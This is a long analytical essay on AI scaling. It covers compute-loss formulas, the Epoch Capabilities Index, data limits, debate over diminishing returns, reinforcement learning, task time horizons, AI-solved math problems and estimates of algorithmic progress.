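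The first half of this argument rests on measurements, but the second half is a conjecture about what the remaining errors consist of. The argument is weak in cases like the example above, because a skill that affects only one token in a thousand has little effect on the average loss, so training does little to instill it. The hypothesis also does not specify how much the loss must fall before a given ability appears, so combining it with the formula does not produce a forecast of superhuman AI.

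Scores on tests of ability rise with training compute, but only above a certain level. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain looked at GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP barely beat guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter.

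### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, is useful only over a limited range of ability, since weak models all fail it and strong ones all get nearly full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

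The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The method finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful benchmark in common, but models from the years between have scores on both easy and hard benchmarks, which link the two.

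Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a gentle slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. ECI's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). On this scale, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162.

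The ECI calculation doesn't use training compute, so any relationship between the two is an empirical finding. The relationship is close to a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (2.718). At that rate, doubling compute adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15, which is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

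This slope probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues therefore also compared models within a family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On their original scale, the slope was 0.22 across all models, 0.18 within Meta's first Llama family, 0.20 within Llama 2 and only 0.12 within Llama 3.1. They could not explain why the last was so low.

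Epoch AI's current scores show the same pattern. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scores 98, and the version with 70 billion scores 114. Meta trained both on the same amount of text, so this is a gain of about 15 points for ten times the compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, the largest model used about fifty times as much compute as the smallest and scores less than 14 points higher, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. Both figures are imprecise because the score of the smallest model in each family is uncertain by at least 6 points in either direction.

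A straight line also depends on the choice of scale. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where modeling assumptions set the intervals, so a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. On that definition, the same data show that 1% more compute brings about 6.5% more capability. Critics who call logarithmic returns poor therefore need to explain what a gain in points means in practice. As one indication, Epoch AI found at the index's launch that a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling in the length of software tasks that models could complete. At that rate, ten times as much compute would make the tasks about eight times as long.

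### Less reliable data since 2024

The relationship between compute and capability has become harder to check since 2024, mainly because companies stopped publishing how much compute they use. Outsiders now estimate it from clues such as the size of a company's data centers. Random errors in these estimates add scatter to a plot of capability against compute and make the fitted line flatter than the true one. The ECI still covers new models because it is calculated only from test scores, but many of those models have no reliable compute figure to compare with their score.

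The compute of the final training run is also a less reliable guide to performance than it used to be. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, or on text that other models wrote. The smaller model then benefits from computation that is not counted in its own total. Ho and colleagues suspect, for example, that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5. They also estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, which the company xAI had released a month earlier. With a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, Grok 4 should have scored about 10 points higher than GPT-5, but it scored 3 points lower.

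Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also changed the trend. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar acceleration on three of four measures. Several things changed within a few months, including the amount of inference compute and the use of reinforcement learning, so the faster trend does not show that pretraining compute became more valuable.

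### How much text is left

The loss formula implies that extra compute helps little in pretraining unless there is also more text to train on. With only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, even a network of unlimited size could not get below a loss of 1.892. The hundredfold increase in compute in the worked example, which also used ten times as much text, reached 1.886.

The amount of text needed to train a model grows with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

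At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about fifty times the compute of the largest runs in Ho and colleagues' data, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But a company that wants a model that is cheap to run might use 200 tokens per parameter. It would then run out of text at 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP, only about five times the compute of those runs. On these numbers, human text is not yet an absolute limit on pretraining, but a few more years of growth in compute could make it one.

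Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as new text, and that further passes helped less and less. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for some repetition, so repeating text does not add much to it.

Synthetic data, which AI models produce, has no fixed limit, but its value depends on whether anyone can check it. Banko and Brill's programs got worse when trained on too many unchecked machine-generated labels. In mathematics and programming, a computer can test whether an answer is right and keep only the good attempts. Developers can then use compute to produce data, so a shortage of text matters less. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in these two fields and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

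Better methods can also help models learn more from each token. Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has done this. If so, data may never become the bottleneck.

### Millidge's case for data

AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data already matters more than the usual accounts suggest, because most "algorithmic progress", the part of AI progress that forecasters do not attribute to compute, comes from better data. He sees few new algorithms since 2022 that had a large effect, apart from reinforcement learning and some changes to the later stages of training, and even those depended on suitable data.

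Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. He considers its design and training setup practically identical to those of Llama 2, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He suspects that Llama 2 would be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. The comparison does not isolate the effect of data, however, because Alibaba also used more compute and trained Qwen3 to reason.

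Millidge also points to how much AI companies spend on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he could tell. AI companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and pay for copies of popular websites on which models can practice. He compares this to the expert systems of the 1980s, which programmers filled with specialists' rules. The need for so much human effort made him expect AGI somewhat later, because it suggests that the models still lack an essential ability to learn.

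He admits that the argument rests on experience and is "theoretically just vibes", and he proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on Dwarkesh Patel's site, reports such an experiment. It combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

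This supports Millidge, but only for small models. Chinchilla's training took almost 60,000 times as much compute. Small models gain more from carefully chosen text because they can absorb less text, and many design improvements were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment at this scale cannot detect. The two gains also overlapped. Multiplying them gives a factor of 44 over the six years, but changing both at once gave a factor of 1.57 a year, or only about 15 over the same period.

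Most of the newer text collections in the experiment were better selections from the same archive of the web, and developers can improve a selection only so far. The experiment did not include synthetic data. According to the article, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, suggested that automated researchers could find better data by training models on different selections and comparing the results. Each comparison would require its own training runs, so overcoming a data shortage this way would use compute for experiments.

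## Whether the returns to more compute are too small

Training a language model with ten times as much compute lowers its loss by less than 3%, according to the corrected scaling formula. AI companies usually treat such formulas as good news because they make the gain predictable. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks they show that current methods use compute very inefficiently.

### The case for poor returns

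Charts of AI progress often put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right stands for ten times as much. A straight line on such a chart means that each gain takes ten times as much compute as the equal gain before it, though it looks like steady improvement. Ord argues that when a method needs exponentially more resources, computer scientists normally take this as a sign that it does not suit the problem. Such growth is typical of brute-force search, which tries every possibility in turn. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but in most fields people would expect at least that much improvement from about 70 times the resources.

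The figures for loss look even worse. In the 2020 scaling law, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, so halving it takes about a million times as much compute. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord called this "quite bad scaling". However, the calculation also counts the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove, as error. Under the corrected version of the 2022 formula, halving the rest takes about 50 times as much compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that increase takes about two and a half years.

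Ord thinks better algorithms do not change the shape of the curve. They may cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, but each further gain of the same size still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord (2026) concludes that all gains from scaling compute are temporary, because exponential growth in inputs cannot continue forever. He adds that this growth may be "masking fundamental deficiencies in the learning algorithms".

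Compute would still be scarce if its returns were poor. If every step forward takes ten times as many chips, a lab will always want more chips than it has. But poor returns do weaken the claim that more compute would be enough to reach superhuman AI, because known methods might need more compute than anybody can build.

Neil Thompson and three colleagues based a forecast on similar reasoning in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They examined how the performance of published systems on tasks such as recognizing images and translating text varied with the compute they used. They later summarized the trend as a ninth-power law, under which halving an error rate takes about 500 times as much compute. They estimated that reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, would cost about $100 billion. They concluded that deep learning would become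 unaffordable unless researchers found much more efficient methods.

Over the next six years, companies built systems that cost far more than any in that study, and methods became much more efficient. The forecast was right that costs would rise steeply, but it was less useful for predicting when progress would stop, partly because it extended the curves for particular benchmarks. Companies were willing to pay much more for a general language model than for a slightly better image classifier.

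### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) used charts that OpenAI had published for its models o1 and o3 to estimate the returns to more compute.

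The charts show scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high school students. For o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The gain from inference compute was almost twice as large, so matching it through reinforcement learning would take about twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times as much compute. Across o1 and o3 together, a 10,000-fold increase took the score from 26% to 88%, which agrees with this estimate.

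Reinforcement learning is inefficient because the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get only one score for the final answer. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives the model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first, because companies started with so little of it that a tenfold increase added little to total training compute. The table shows how each tenfold increase changes that total, with pretraining counted as 1.

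| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

In July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already reached the end of the second row. Ord thought other companies were close behind. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which any further gains from this source would take much more compute.

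He also guessed that reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase in compute to match the step from one GPT generation to the next. He assumed that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference, citing Jones's experiments with Hex as part of the evidence. But Jones found that ten times the training replaced only about fifteen times the search. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a 225-fold increase in inference, and reinforcement learning would need about a 50,000-fold increase. Either increase is out of reach for a company that already uses half its training compute for reinforcement learning.

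OpenAI's charts cover one benchmark and leave out the absolute amounts of compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time for a more systematic study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off at a ceiling. The straight lines in OpenAI's charts are probably the middle of such a curve.

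Suppose a model starts with a score of 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and 10,000 processor-hours of training produce half of the possible gain. With a typical S-curve, it would score 40% after 10,000 hours, 56% after 100,000 and 59.6% after a million. The last tenfold increase would add less than four points. Khatri and colleagues found that training recipes differ in their ceilings, though many details of a recipe affect only how efficiently the model approaches its ceiling. A lab near the ceiling would therefore gain little from using more chips for the same training run. It needs a better recipe, a stronger starting model or different problems.

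In a forum comment on *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" in 2026. By mid-2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no slowdown. Claude Fable 5 came ten months after GPT-5 and scored 12 points higher, which matches the earlier trend of 14 points a year.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A model can use more inference compute to improve an answer by writing out a longer chain of reasoning or by attempting the problem many times.

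Ord (2025) estimated how much of reasoning models' improvement comes from longer reasoning by comparing them with the ordinary models they were probably built on. He credited reinforcement learning with any improvement that remained when both models used the same number of tokens, and longer reasoning with the rest. Longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gain on three benchmarks. In one case, the extra training added only about 1% to the cost of building the model, but using its full ability takes about 30 times as much computation on every question because the reasoning is about 30 times as long.

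The returns can look absurdly small on individual problems. In the same interview, Ord described a puzzle that his ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes. A preview version of o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve it.

Repeated attempts are easier to analyze. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

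| Attempts | Chance of a success if p = 1% | Chance of a success if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

On a single hard problem, ten times as many attempts therefore give nearly ten times the chance of success until success becomes likely, so the returns are not logarithmic. A benchmark score can still rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts if the problems vary widely in difficulty. For example, if equal numbers of problems have success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on per attempt, each tenfold increase in attempts makes one more group likely to be solved. If the model lacks an idea that the solution needs, its chance of success may be zero however many attempts it makes.

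### When no checker exists

The table assumes that somebody can recognize the successful attempt. If p is 1%, a hundred attempts will probably include a correct answer, but a user who cannot tell which one it is and picks at random has a 1% chance of being right, the same as with a single attempt.

A common substitute for a checker is to take the model's most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one wrong answer 30% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. With enough attempts, the right answer will almost certainly win the vote. But if the first two percentages are swapped, more attempts make the final answer almost certainly wrong. Across a whole benchmark, more attempts stop helping once voting has found the model's most common answer to every question.

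An unreliable checker also limits how much extra attempts help. If p is 1% and the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, only about half of the answers it accepts will be right, however many attempts the model makes. If p is 0.01%, only about 1% will be right. Extra attempts on harder problems therefore help only if the checker is very accurate.

Mathematics has such a checker in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Software has automatic tests, although a program can pass incomplete tests and still be wrong. In both fields, the checkers that select good answers also provide the rewards for reinforcement learning. Ord thinks benchmarks now overstate general progress because companies train mostly on abilities that they care about and can check.

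Companies also run several agents as a swarm, in which agents divide the work and exchange results. In Ord's analysis, summarized in the newsletter *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent, but it could finish in half the time because the four worked in parallel. Swarms may do relatively better on very long tasks, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and Ord guesses that a single agent gains less from further reasoning once it has to compress its earlier work.

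### Why poor returns can bring fast progress

If compute grows by a constant percentage each year, a quantity that rises with the logarithm of compute will grow by a constant amount each year. At the slope in Epoch AI's data, each year of 4.5-fold growth in training compute adds about 10 points to the capabilities index. Ord accepts that compute has driven progress this way, but he disputes how long the growth in compute can last, which depends on money, chips and power.

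He also grants that expensive progress can be worth the money. A system that could do much of the world's work would repay enormous costs, and companies may earn enough from each generation of systems to pay for the next.

Another reply to Ord is that small reductions in error can let a model complete tasks it would otherwise fail. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with a 1% chance of error per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and with a 0.5% chance of error, 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete at even odds, so if the error rate fell exponentially, that length would grow exponentially.

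This explains why modest gains can matter a lot, but the loss formula alone predicts smaller gains than those seen recently. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third. If step errors fell in proportion, models could complete tasks only about 1.5 times as long. In Epoch AI's figures, a tenfold increase in compute went with tasks about eight times as long. Step errors must therefore have fallen much faster than average prediction error, probably because companies also improved the data and trained models on the tasks themselves.

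Some problems may also be solvable only when enough compute is spent on a single answer. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, agrees that costly inference would do little for everyday use, but suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its writer was unsure whether this was true.

The remaining reply is that costs are falling. If the compute needed for a result falls by two-thirds each year, a result that costs $27 million now will cost $1 million in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. Ord is right that this doesn't change the shape of the curve, but the shape matters less to users when the whole curve keeps moving, because they can get large gains without spending more.

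### The trend in time horizons

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. METR records how long human experts take to do each task, then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance falls to 50%.

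Time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The later figure is uncertain because most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR has since added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the trend was still exponential in November 2026.

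Time horizons grew much faster than the logarithmic returns on many benchmarks would suggest. But the simple model of independent errors does not fit them well. If errors were independent, the tasks an AI completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about an hour, or one fourteenth of the 50% horizon, so some short tasks must be hard for reasons other than the number of steps.

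Compute explains a good part of the trend. For several years, training compute and time horizons both grew about three- to fourfold a year. From 2024, time horizons grew eight- to tenfold a year, but growth in training compute did not speed up to match. If the old relationship still held, ordinary growth in compute would account for a little over half of the newer trend on a logarithmic scale. Even that overstates compute's share, because methods were also improving in the earlier period. Much of the rest came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which use compute but only became useful once researchers had learned how to train reasoning models.

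Epoch AI's comparison of four capability measures fits this explanation. Progress accelerated on three of the measures but not on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions, though it had little WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models.

The horizon also does not include the cost of running the model. In *The Scaling Series*, Ord asks whether the cost of agents is rising even faster than the length of their tasks. If so, the trend would overstate what people can afford to automate.

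### Solved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of fast progress on work that a computer can check. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them. In the six months to December 2026, AI systems, or mathematicians relying heavily on them, solved 32 of the top 100. Mathematicians had solved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

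| Rank of problem | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal Claude models to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Brute-force search would be most useful for finding counterexamples, because a program can test candidates one at a time. But explicit counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the human results of the last decade.

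Most solutions used little inference compute. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates an average of 2.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or about $110. One H100 chip at full speed could do that much computation in under eight hours. Translating a proof into Lean cost more, about $940 on average. Anybody could have bought this much computation for GPT-4 in 2023, but it would almost certainly not have produced these proofs.

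Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October after trying about 4,000. They put the compute for each result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, but this covers only the successes. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the true cost per result was about eleven times higher, which is still small next to a mathematician's salary. Almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

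A few problems took far more compute. Binder estimates that OpenAI spent 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $2.7 million, on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. That is about 24,000 times the average and twice the compute that trained GPT-3. It is good evidence that using a very large amount of compute for inference can sometimes produce a result that a small amount would not.

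For the typical problem, the improvement came mainly from the model. Training compute contributed, as did better methods and training on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI used an unreleased model and has not published the figures outsiders would need to tell how much each contributed. The count does show that logarithmic returns on a benchmark are a poor guide to practical results, because models can improve steadily for years without solving a famous problem and then solve it for a hundred dollars.

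### Fast progress without general superintelligence

Some skeptics accept all of this and still doubt that it leads to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman engineers of large computer systems within a few years. He points out that the goals of this work, such as how many tokens a chip processes per second, are easy to measure. He expects such work to make AI much cheaper and to automate much of pretraining research in two or three years. But he does not expect it to change what kind of thing the models are, and he doubts that superhuman ability will have much economic value outside mathematics and programming.

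On this view, good ideas become more valuable as engineering gets easier, so compute alone would not be enough. Lambert's argument is stronger for tasks that cannot be checked than for tasks that people have not yet learned to check, because developers keep finding ways to turn unfamiliar work into scored exercises. However, he says that many of the exercises they buy today are low quality.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR update that Newsroom America describes, reports how models did on some work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Lambert's distinction for the models of 2026, but they do not show how quickly such abilities improve.

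In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that AI's feedback on its own progress would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain acceleration without extra people or hardware. One of his examples is OpenAI, where AI use per researcher, measured in tokens, rose 124-fold, but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase in experiments, the elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens was about 0.1. That is very low, but experiments also need their own chips, and a shortage of those chips could explain why more AI labor added so little.

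In a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed and do much less to make harder problems solvable. Ord's figures for swarms are less discouraging, though he had hoped agents would get in one another's way more than they do, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

The main answer to Naam comes from Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before late 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the speedup. It found no strong diminishing returns so far. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.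 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Naam and METR could both be right, since AI can double the pace of research and still be too weak to keep accelerating it. Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of more chips. A better test would be to see whether progress kept speeding up at a company whose compute had stopped growing.

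## How far better algorithms depend on more compute

Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result severalfold each year, and a company's researchers could keep looking for them even if its compute stopped growing. This progress is strong evidence against treating hardware as the bottleneck only if algorithms would have improved about as fast without the growth in compute.

### Measuring what compute leaves unexplained

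Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on the same few collections of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which both penalty terms also shrink by a fixed percentage each year, and used that yearly reduction to measure how much methods had improved.

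Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (range 5 to 14 months), falling to about a third each year. With compute held fixed, a year of better methods therefore lowered the loss about as much as tripling the compute would have.

They also found that compute contributed more than algorithms did. In an extrapolation covering 2014 to 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 58% of the combined growth.

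Nobody observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, and Ho and colleagues warned that recent innovations might help little in small models. They also tried formulas in which the benefit of a larger model or more data changes over time. These fitted the data almost as well, so the data could not show whether algorithms help equally at every scale.

The method also assumes that all labs have equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that if labs with better algorithms tend to train on less data, the method will underestimate the benefit of data and overestimate algorithmic progress. Whitfill compares the fitted benefit of data with the benefit in controlled experiments and estimates, as a rough first pass, that the method overstates the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. If the true growth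 rate were one-ninth of the estimate, an estimated tripling each year would actually be an increase of about 13%.

### Estimates since 2025

Most newer estimates are higher, partly because they include some of the training that follows pretraining. The 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues, which introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, got different rates from different methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to match an earlier level of capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the first author of both Ho studies, reviewed the evidence and gave his own best guess.

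| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method |
| MIRI, December 2025 | All training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) |

The higher figures are based on few models, and extrapolating from a single pair can give an absurd result. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, as it did from Grok 4 to GPT-5, it would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

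Distillation also inflates the figures. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but somebody had to train the larger model first. These estimates are therefore better evidence of how fast followers can catch up than of how fast the leading lab could advance on fixed compute.

Anson Ho's best guess is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year, but he finds this hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have broadly similar designs, yet his estimate implies that the newer model's training was about a million times more efficient. He thinks better data explains part of the gap, as Millidge argues. The rest may come from a few algorithms that help more as compute grows.

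### What the experiments found

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with old and new designs. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method needs to reach the same loss.

The researchers began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) or the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of these changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the move to the transformer itself, made a 7.9-fold difference, compared with 21.7-fold if the separate gains had multiplied.

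According to published estimates, mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, add another factor of about 2, better training text adds about 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens add about 1.6. These bring the total to about 76, which is roughly 290 times too small to explain a gain of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained three designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The first was a modern transformer, and the second was a transformer without the main improvements made since 2017. The third was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading type of language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token in its input.

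For each design, they fitted a power law to the reducible loss:

- Modern transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093
- Older transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements made since 2017 help about as much at any scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so it falls further behind as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

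The other change whose benefit depends on scale was the Chinchilla rebalancing, the move to smaller models trained on more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this benefit rather than measuring it in experiments. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, a developer following the 2020 advice would train a network of about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train about 10 billion parameters on 208 billion tokens. By their formula, rebalancing cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at the 2023 scale and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP.

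The formula uses the original Chinchilla constants, which later work found to fit poorly. With the corrected constants, the saving at the 2023 scale is only about 2.3-fold. The calculation also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

Finally, Gundlach and colleagues extended all these trends to the 2023 scale:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of total (logarithmic) |
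|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The remaining gap to the 22,000-fold estimate is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, many small innovations left out of the experiments, or errors in the extrapolation.

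### Small scale and frontier scale

If this account is right, algorithms have improved much less for people with small computers than for the largest companies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain at 10^16 FLOP could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would bring in ten years. The 3,360-fold gain at the frontier works out to about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, but a large part of it came from using the same two changes at ever larger scale rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

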